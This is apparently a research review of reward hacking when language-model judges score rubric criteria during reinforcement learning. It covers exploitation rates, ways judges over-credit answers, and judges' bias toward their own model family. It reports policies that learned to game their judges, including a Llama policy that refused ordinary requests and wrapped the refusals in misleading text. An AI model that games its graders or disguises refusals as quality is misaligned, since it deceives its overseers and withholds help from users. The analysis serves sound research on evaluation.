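Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but the percentages are shares of *all* criteria, which is why each row adds up to 100, apart from rounding. A false-positive rate is normally the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met, which would be higher. The panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available points on medical prompts and 30% on science prompts. If roughly 70% of the criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini credited about one in seven of the unmet medical criteria and more than a quarter of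 the unmet science criteria.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that a judge that wrongly accepts responses can reinforce ones that fail the rubric, while a judge that wrongly rejects them can slow learning but doesn't reward failure. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted more than four times as often as it wrongly rejected.

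Qwen3-30B-A3B, a free open model, was a worse candidate judge than GPT-4o-mini. It over-credited 37.1% of the medical criteria and missed only 1.0%. No policy was trained on its scores in these experiments, so the weak-judge results don't show how badly a cheap judge can do.

### The exploitation rate

A rising training score mixes real improvement with credit for nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by looking only at what the policy had recently gained. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint and didn't at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject:

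$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three reference judges mark it as unmet.

In an example with 100 equally weighted criteria, the training judge credits 50 at one checkpoint and 58 at the next, so the training score rises by 8 points. The policy has kept 46 of its earlier credits, lost 4 and gained 12. The panel reads the responses behind the 12 new credits. All three judges accept 4 of them, the panel splits over 2, and all three reject 6. The exploitation rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

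The same verdicts can give a different rate when the weights are unequal. If the 6 rejected criteria each had a weight of 1 and the other 6 new ones each had a weight of 3, the rate would be 6 out of 24, or 25%.

The two criteria on which the panel split count in the policy's favour, so Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. This is fair as long as the three reference judges aren't all too strict in the same way. The calculation excludes the 46 older credits, even if they are undeserved. A rate of 50% therefore means half of the latest credit is undeserved, but it doesn't measure how much undeserved credit the policy has in total.

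### Results under each judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose steeply in both fields. The panel's score for the same responses rose much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together. The exploitation rate remained between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. That is far better, but the panel still unanimously rejected around a fifth of what the policy newly got credit for.

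The judge over-credits 10.3% of medical criteria, yet its exploitation rate is 39% at the very first checkpoint, because the two figures have different denominators. The exploitation rate covers only new credits, which leave out the criteria that the policy was already meeting. Those are the easy ones to judge, so mistakes make up a much larger share of what remains. The starting level therefore mostly reflects the judge, but the rise from 39% to 65% still needs explaining.

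Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with two larger policies from the same family, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, like the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger policies gave better answers throughout, according to the panel's scores, but the proportion of new credit that was undeserved grew just as fast. Within this range, more capable policies were neither more honest nor noticeably better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

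### A check on HealthBench

The gap between the judge's and the panel's scores might come from quirks in the panel or in RubricHub's machine-written criteria. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 grading against physicians' criteria. The table also gives the panel's score for the weak-judge run on the RubricHub test prompts.

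| Training step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge | Panel's score, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 | 0.379 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose by 0.078 to a peak at step 200, then lost 0.015, or 19% of that gain, by step 450. These figures are calculated from the scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' table, although they write that the policy lost 25% of its gain.

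A drop of 0.015 from the highest of ten measurements is weak evidence by itself, since chance probably inflated the highest one slightly. Comparing the two runs gives stronger evidence, because on the same 1,000 prompts the strong-judge policy's lead grew from 0.010 at step 200 to 0.039 at step 450. The grader's inconsistency probably doesn't explain this either. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 regraded a complete set of HealthBench answers on another day, and the aggregate results held, although some individual comparisons changed.

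The table shows that by step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge had made 88% of the other policy's HealthBench gain. So a policy can still learn a good deal when its judge is wrong about a large part of the new credit it gives, as long as there are plenty of real improvements left to reward. Even at step 450, the weak-judge policy scored well above the model it started from, so this wasn't reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. But by then it had stopped improving and slipped slightly, while its training score rose steadily.

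### Three ways to give undeserved credit

Over the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations, and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. The researchers clustered these sentences into three types of failure, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned every case to a type. The examples in the table are invented.

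| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and rechecking kidney function within a week | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Implied content | 34.6% | States that the patient must not drive on the day of the procedure | "Ask a friend to take you home afterwards." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Recommends a ferritin test | "Your doctor can check for anaemia." |

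**Part of a compound criterion.** Nearly all of these cases (32.9% of the total) involved a criterion that required two things and a response that supplied one. In the rest, the response gave too few items from a list. This was the most common mistake for both training judges, even though the grading instructions explicitly told them to mark a criterion as unmet if any part is missing, except where the parts are only examples introduced by words like "such as".

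**Implied content.** In about half of these cases, the judge inferred from context a required claim that the response never made. In the rest, the response made the claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also asked for. The missing explanation of partial dosing in the bicarbonate example would fall in this second group.

Whether an inference deserves credit depends partly on convention. The default grading prompt in *Autorubric* allows a response to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through its context or tone. Under that rule, the advice to ask a friend for a lift might pass. The instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used don't address implied content, so the panel's strictness about it was its own interpretation. Some of the 34.6% may be disagreements about the rules rather than mistakes.

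In most cases of **loose matching**, the judge checked only that the response was on the right topic. In the others, it accepted a related concept in place of the required one. For example, advice to check for anaemia does not meet a requirement to order a ferritin test, which measures iron stores, because a doctor can check for anaemia without one.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science, or between the start and end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from rubric judging in general rather than from one model's weaknesses.

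They may well be right, but there are more mundane reasons for the mix to look alike. Both judges applied the same rubrics, and a rubric with many two-part criteria gives any judge many chances to give credit when a response meets only half of one. The same model also described every case, and it was instructed to identify why the training judge "was fooled", which presumes that the panel was right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also objects that Mahmoud and colleagues document the failures without examining what makes judges prone to them.

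Evidence from outside the study supports the view that stronger models make the same mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists errors by judges of coding work and research reports. In one, GPT-5.4, a member of the reference panel, had to check whether a programmer had merged similar tests into one reusable test. It identified some merged tests, missed the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the criterion as met. This is the same error as crediting a compound criterion when only half of it is met. It is also a good reason to require all three reference judges to agree before calling a credit undeserved.

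The mix of errors stayed stable during training, so the policy more likely learned a general way of writing that touches on many criteria without fully meeting them than one particular trick. If it had learned a single trick, the corresponding type of error should have taken over. The growth in response length fits this explanation. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, and in science to 2.4 and 1.6 times. A longer response mentions more things, and a lenient judge can find something in it to match almost any criterion. This is only a correlation, however, and nobody has yet tested it by holding length fixed.

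### Could random errors produce the same climb?

The exploitation rate is a fraction, so it can rise just because the part of its denominator outside the numerator shrinks. A rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training pushed the policy towards the judge's mistakes, although the word "exploitation" implies it did.

Suppose a rubric set has 1,000 equally weighted criteria, of which about 700 stay unmet throughout. The judge credits each unmet criterion at random with 5% probability, independently at each checkpoint. That produces about 35 undeserved credits per checkpoint, of which about 33 are new, because a random error rarely hits the same criterion twice in a row. Early in training, the policy also starts to meet 50 criteria between checkpoints, so 33 of the 83 new credits are undeserved, an exploitation rate of 40%. Later, real progress slows to 18 criteria between checkpoints,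 and the rate rises to 33 out of 51, or 65%.

This almost exactly matches the climb that Mahmoud and colleagues report for medicine, even though the judge here never got worse and the policy never exploited anything. The rate alone therefore can't establish exploitation, so we need three other results to determine whether it occurred.

The most direct evidence is the gap between the training score and the panel's score. In the example, the policy has about 35 undeserved credits at both the start and the end, so the two scores rise together. In the actual runs under the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Undeserved credits must have been accumulating, which wouldn't happen if the judge's errors were independent and random.

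GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, also makes errors, and progress slowed in its medical run too: after step 200, the HealthBench score rose at about an eighth of its earlier pace. If random errors and slowing progress fully explained the rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge, the rate should have risen under the strong judge as well. It stayed within 5 percentage points of its starting value. This is probably because the policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so criteria that it really does meet some of the time keep dropping out and returning as new, deserved credits, which keeps the denominator from shrinking much. The same thing happens under the weak judge, which makes the random-error explanation less plausible there too. The comparison is imperfect because the strong-judge policies were still improving slightly late in training and the weak-judge ones weren't.

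Performance on HealthBench also declined, which noise alone shouldn't cause. The decline is small, so it is weaker evidence than the growing gap, but it supports the same conclusion.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added mistakes to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. The researchers held the checker's false-positive rate (here, the share of wrong answers it accepts) constant.

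The results were very different when the policy could trigger the mistakes. In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. In another, the checker accepted anything that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write what looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly" instead, the policy opened its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy stalled but didn't collapse.

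A policy picks up whatever habits accompany the behavior that earns reward, and the damage depends on those habits. In these models, code-like text happened to accompany wrong answers, while a near miss usually comes with a decent attempt. The errors in the Scale AI runs look much more like near misses, since a response usually had to contain half of what a criterion asked for, or something close to it, to get undeserved credit. This may be why the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge stalled and slipped a little instead of collapsing, although a medical rubric is very different from an arithmetic checker that only marks answers right or wrong.

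Egashira and colleagues could track the false-positive rate through training because they knew the right answers. The same measurement would settle most of the question about rubric judges. It would take the criteria the panel considers unmet and compare the share that the training judge credits at the start of training with the share it credits at the end. A rising share would show that the policy's responses were becoming more likely to mislead the judge, regardless of how fast the policy really improved. The table of judge errors in the Scale AI paper covers only the untrained policy's responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, recommends reporting a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

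The survey also includes a study of programming tasks in which incomplete tests passed some faulty programs and inflated the training reward. But the share of such passes didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected.

The weak-judge runs probably show exploitation, in the mild sense that training favoured whatever the judge over-credited. It is less clear how much of the rise from 39% to 65% exploitation explains, because slowing progress may have contributed several points. The 65% does not measure the share of the policy's learning that was fake.

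### One run per setting

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once because repeating the runs with different random seeds would have taken too much compute. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model used 16 high-end processors for a day and a half, and the largest model needed 32 of them for about four days. Their confidence intervals therefore show how much the results might vary with other test prompts, but not how much they might vary if the policies were trained again.

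Results can vary a lot between otherwise identical runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on maths problems in which 5 of 10 such runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. They say that several important results, including the Scale AI paper's, rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the weak-judge finding, because the climb appeared in both fields and at all three model sizes. That is four separate runs, since the 7-billion-parameter medical run belongs to both comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a reference score that peaked near step 240 and then fell while over-crediting grew. Those later runs at Scale AI used the newer Qwen3-8B and the same weak judge, again with one run per condition. The evidence for a flat exploitation rate under the strong judge is weaker,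 since it comes from two runs with one judge and one policy size.

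## Does a better judge solve the problem?

A better judge helps. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B sharply reduced the undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. But a judge's accuracy on a test doesn't reliably predict how much it will help, so it is hard to know which judge is better before spending days of computing time training a model against it.

A "better" judge can mean one that agrees more often with a reference on a fixed set of responses, which is easy to check. It can also mean one that stays accurate while training pushes a policy towards whatever the judge scores highly. A judge can be better in the first sense but not the second, because a fixed set contains few of the responses that a trained policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead for this reason when the benchmark's responses differ substantially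 from the policy's own.

### A well-correlated judge can still choose badly

The usual measure of agreement can mislead even before training changes anything. Suppose two judges each score two responses to three prompts.

| Prompt | Response | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | second | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
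| 3 | first | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Judge A's scores correlate at 0.92 with true quality because they are high for the prompt with good responses and low for the prompt with bad ones. But within every prompt, Judge A scores the worse response higher. Judge B's scores don't reflect the differences in quality between prompts, so their correlation is only 0.20, yet it always scores the better response higher. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so training with Judge A would make the policy worse on all three prompts, while training with Judge B would improve it.

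Real judges are less extreme. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised the judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at choosing between similar answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference raised the overall correlation of five judges by about 23% on average, but barely changed the quality of the answers they selected.

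Stronger judges tended to select better answers. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible gain over random choice, while Llama-3.3-70B captured only 18.6%. A pilot with 24 prompts was closer to GRPO conditions because all four answers to each prompt came from the same model. In that pilot, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference judge but captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The exact figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but responses from a single policy are probably harder to tell apart than responses from several models.

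Many of the GPT-5 judge's failures were ties, and asking it to compare answers directly can help, but not dependably. With two answers per prompt, direct comparison raised the share of the gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg had GPT-5 compare every pair among four answers, the share was 68.6%, lower than the 79.8% from scoring each answer separately on the same 40 prompts.

Ties also matter in rubric training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and science rubrics, using judges that either answered yes or no for each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer tied responses in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the yes/no verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. The ratings still produced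 the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The differences were mostly small, and GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that scored the outcomes, but a judge that makes a few more mistakes can evidently be more useful if it distinguishes more responses.

*QUBRIC* (2026) similarly reports that its 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary one as a source of rubric rewards. The paper's explanation is that reliable and discriminating use of the rubric matters more than a judge's general capability.

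A judge's errors can also depend on how developers prompt it. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient when Zhang and colleagues asked it about all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Mahmoud and colleagues always asked about all the criteria in one call, so this format may have caused some of GPT-4o-mini's over-crediting.

### How well accuracy predicts training

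The clearest case for choosing a judge by its accuracy comes from agents that operate a phone. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter agent with four different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
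| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The two judges were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 had higher precision, meaning that more of the attempts it accepted had succeeded, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. This fits the view that crediting failed attempts harms training more than missing successful ones, although it is a single comparison. Whether a phone task was completed is also a much more definite question than whether a medical answer is good.

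Earlier work found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, though benchmark accuracy does predict best-of-*n* selection well.

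Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how judges' accuracy changes during training. The policies solved school maths problems, and the judges assessed whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. A program used the right answer to track which solutions were actually correct. The table shows a policy with 0.5 billion parameters under three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The second column gives the probability that a judge, before training, scores a correct solution above an incorrect one.

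| Judge size | Ranks correctly | Wrong answers accepted, start → late | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The better judges limited the damage, but even for the best one, the share of wrong answers it accepted had nearly tripled by late in training. It accepted one answer, from a larger policy, that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

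Across all 12 pairings of policy and model judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With the program as the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the model judges were limiting its improvement. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the program, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge isn't evidence against that judge. Wang's study is small, and the policies learned little under any reward, but it supports paying for a better judge.

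### A more accurate judge with a worse blind spot

Developers can't predict from a judge's average accuracy which of its errors a policy will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied maths judges that sometimes accepted text containing no solution. To predict which kinds of such text a policy will learn to write, they multiply how often the policy already writes each kind by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result its "exposure".

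Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time earns less than one reward per step, so it should take much longer to spread. In all 12 main runs where a policy learned a trick, the first one it learned had the highest exposure. That trick was also the one that fooled the judge most often in only six of those runs.

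One of the judges was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%). But on hard problems, policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge accept certain non-answers far more often.

Policies learned tricks only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted trick may be the only rewarded response in its group, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. In these runs, the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A judge that is safe to use on prompts the policy can already handle may therefore fail on those where the policy has the most to learn.

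Lyu and colleagues added the known tricks to the policy's fine-tuning data because only 19 of nearly 175,000 responses from the original policy contained any of them. Their results therefore predict which available flaw a policy will exploit first, but not how often policies discover such flaws on their own.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tests whether this makes a judge safer to train against. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, using up to about 164,000 examples.

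The direct scorers among these judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference. All of the judges gave each response one overall score and did not score separate criteria.

Direct scorers and reasoning judges had close scores on a fixed test set. The scores are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter direct scorer reached 87.8, between the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9) and the 8-billion-parameter one (89.3). A developer with only these figures would have preferred the large direct scorer to the smallest of these reasoning judges.

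Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps against each judge. The training judge and GPT-OSS-120B both scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Under every direct scorer, the policies' training score climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while their reference score peaked and then dropped. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with reward models. A larger direct scorer generally raised the peak and delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried with the largest scorer.

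The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges showed no such drop. Their reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. If we looked only at those scores, we would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### What earned the high scores

The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusals with text that misled judges into approving them. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout. The late surge in the reference score probably marked the point when the policies learned to exploit the judge, although it looked like a breakthrough in quality.

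The judges already had instructions to look for responses crafted to win a high score and to mark them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. That score put the 8-billion-parameter model just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models.

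The first Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's coding, maths and other hard prompts, where the baseline was the stronger o3-mini. But demanding tasks do not reliably protect a judge. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that reasoned about pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, second only to o3 on each. It also relied on misleading text. GPT-4.1 often treated extra requirements that the policy had invented as if the user had asked for them.

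The two Qwen policies, however, didn't reach the Llama policy's level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. With reasoning judges of only 1.7 billion parameters, the reference score still fell, though less than with direct scorers of the same size.

### Why the reasoning judges behaved differently

Liu and colleagues changed the judges' training to find out what had kept the reference score high.

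| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct | 87.8 | fell |
| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | fell or stayed low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics in the second row, one for each instruction. They raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, and improved it slightly afterwards. The fine-tuned direct scorer with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained on its scores still went wrong. This result doesn't show how well rubric rewards work in general, because the judge read the rubric and then gave a single score. A judge that scores each criterion separately might have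 been harder to mislead.

The two 4-billion-parameter judges, one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and the other only on its scores, differ by less than one point in agreement, but their policies performed very differently. Longer reasoning also helped. As the reasoning that 8-billion-parameter judges wrote before scoring increased from about 43 to 200 to 980 tokens, their policies improved by the reference score. The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B also rose, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, so the extra reasoning may have helped partly by making them more accurate.

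Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that judges benefit from learning how a reference judge reaches its verdicts. The results fit equally well with a less flattering explanation, which is that a judge that imitates GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may also copy its blind spots. Training against such a judge would then lead the policy to responses that both judges overrate, and the reference score would rise. A direct scorer imitates the reference judge less closely and has weaknesses of its own, so a policy that exploits those weaknesses gets low scores from the reference judge. On this account, the policy exploited both kinds of judge, but the exploitation was harder to detect with the reasoning judges.

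Other studies give no general reason to trust judges more when they write before they decide. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that in maths, judges that generate text were easier to fool than ones that output a verdict directly, and that a direct judge also resisted exploitation in training. Those judges could compare an answer with the correct one, which a judge of creative writing can't do. In Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiments, judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was greatest with the weaker judge, perhaps because writing a poor explanation first led it to a poor verdict.

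### When the reference judge is wrong too

Most experiments in this field measure quality by a stronger judge's scores. Even after Liu and colleagues' result, a gap between those scores and the training judge's is good evidence of a problem, since at least one judge must be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the responses are good, because both judges could be giving high scores to bad responses.

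Mahmoud and colleagues' finding of a widening gap under GPT-4o-mini still indicates a problem. Their other main finding, that GPT-OSS-120B closely matches the panel, is less reassuring than it looked because an 8-billion-parameter policy has now fooled GPT-OSS-120B. Their separate check on HealthBench relied on GPT-4.1, which the same policy fooled on Arena-Hard-V2.

A panel of three judges is less likely to share a mistake, but the exploitation rate would miss a response that fooled even one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued errors that look nothing like the Llama policy's refusals, but they could only include errors that the whole panel noticed.

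Zhang and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to judge error because they depend on GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone. Their small policies may never have found a way to mislead it, and differences of a few points don't suggest that they did, but the scores can't rule it out. The maths experiments by Wang and by Lyu and colleagues are more reliable because a program that had the correct answers measured the damage.

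Open-ended tasks have no such program, but people can still read the responses. The Llama policy's strategy was obvious to anyone who read its responses, even though GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both gave them excellent scores.

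## Does it matter which model family the judge comes from?

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the two judges that gave the Llama policy's refusals excellent scores, are both OpenAI models. An obvious precaution is to take the second judge from a different family, meaning another developer or lineage, though judges from different developers share more mistakes than one might expect. A judge's family affects its scores enough to change the ranking of closely matched models, but there is much less evidence about how it affects what a policy learns.

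### Self-preference, family preference and preference leakage

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own text higher than the text deserves. Zheng and colleagues reported this in a 2023 study of language models as judges and called it self-enhancement bias. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it.

Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from other models in its family, as when a large Qwen model overrates the answers of a small one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured it in 2025, after adjusting for answer quality.

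In preference leakage, as Dawei Li and colleagues described it, one model writes training data for a second model, and a judge related to the first then scores the second too highly. Judge rewards could have a similar effect without such data. The policy learns to write what its judge scores highly, and related judges may then score it too highly as well.

### How much judges favour their own family

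A judge from a strong family may pick that family's answers simply because they are better, which makes family preference hard to measure. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open families answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements, and no judge judged its own text.

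The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties and contradictory verdicts counting as half a win.

| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points. A more obvious method, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi slightly biased against itself, at −0.4. This is because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi wrote the worst.

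To look for an explanation, Awuni and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support from several features of the answers. After controlling for quality, style, length and family identity, the coefficient for "same family" was 0.299, or about 35% higher odds of support. When they added the text's likelihood under the judge, which measures how well the judge predicts each successive token, the coefficient fell to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds.

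Judges gave each token a typical probability of about one half in text from their own model family, compared with a quarter in text from other families. Much of the preference for the judge's own family therefore coincides with a preference for predictable text. This doesn't show that predictability causes the family preference, since whatever makes text predictable to a judge might also make it better by that judge's standards. The probability measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

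Human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't account for the preference, although the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they labelled. Answer order was a bigger problem than model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

### Does a rubric reduce self-preference?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 medical questions that practising US physicians had submitted. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6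 Sol.

When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric on 100 of the questions, self-preference averaged 1.26 places, almost the same as with it. The rubric evidently neither caused the self-preference nor did much to reduce it.

That rubric was much looser than the ones in training, though. Judges scored five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, from 0 to 5, and their rankings didn't have to follow their scores. Yes/no criteria written for one prompt should leave less room for bias, but Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found self-preference with yes/no criteria too, even fully objective ones.

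Telling judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, by 0.09 places, so it doesn't depend on knowing the author. It may not depend much on being the author either. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes self-preference with family preference, but their two results allow a rough separation. Let $s$ be the lift a judge gives its own answer and $f$ the lift it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. If both averages weight all answers equally, then

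$$\frac{s+f}{2}=1.27\qquad\text{and}\qquad s-\frac{f}{7}=1.22,$$

because one of the seven other judges is the sibling. The solution is about 1.39 places for $s$ and 1.16 for $f$. By this estimate, judges favoured a sibling's answer almost as strongly as their own. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is still possible that some judges ranked their own family's answers correctly and the others ranked them too low.

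### Rankings often survive

A bias of this size doesn't necessarily change which model wins. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that ranks models with judges from several developers. Leaving out judges from the same family as the model under test changed no rankings and moved no score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was an easy test to pass, since it compared only three older models whose scores were mostly far apart. On one set of science questions, the models scored 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843.

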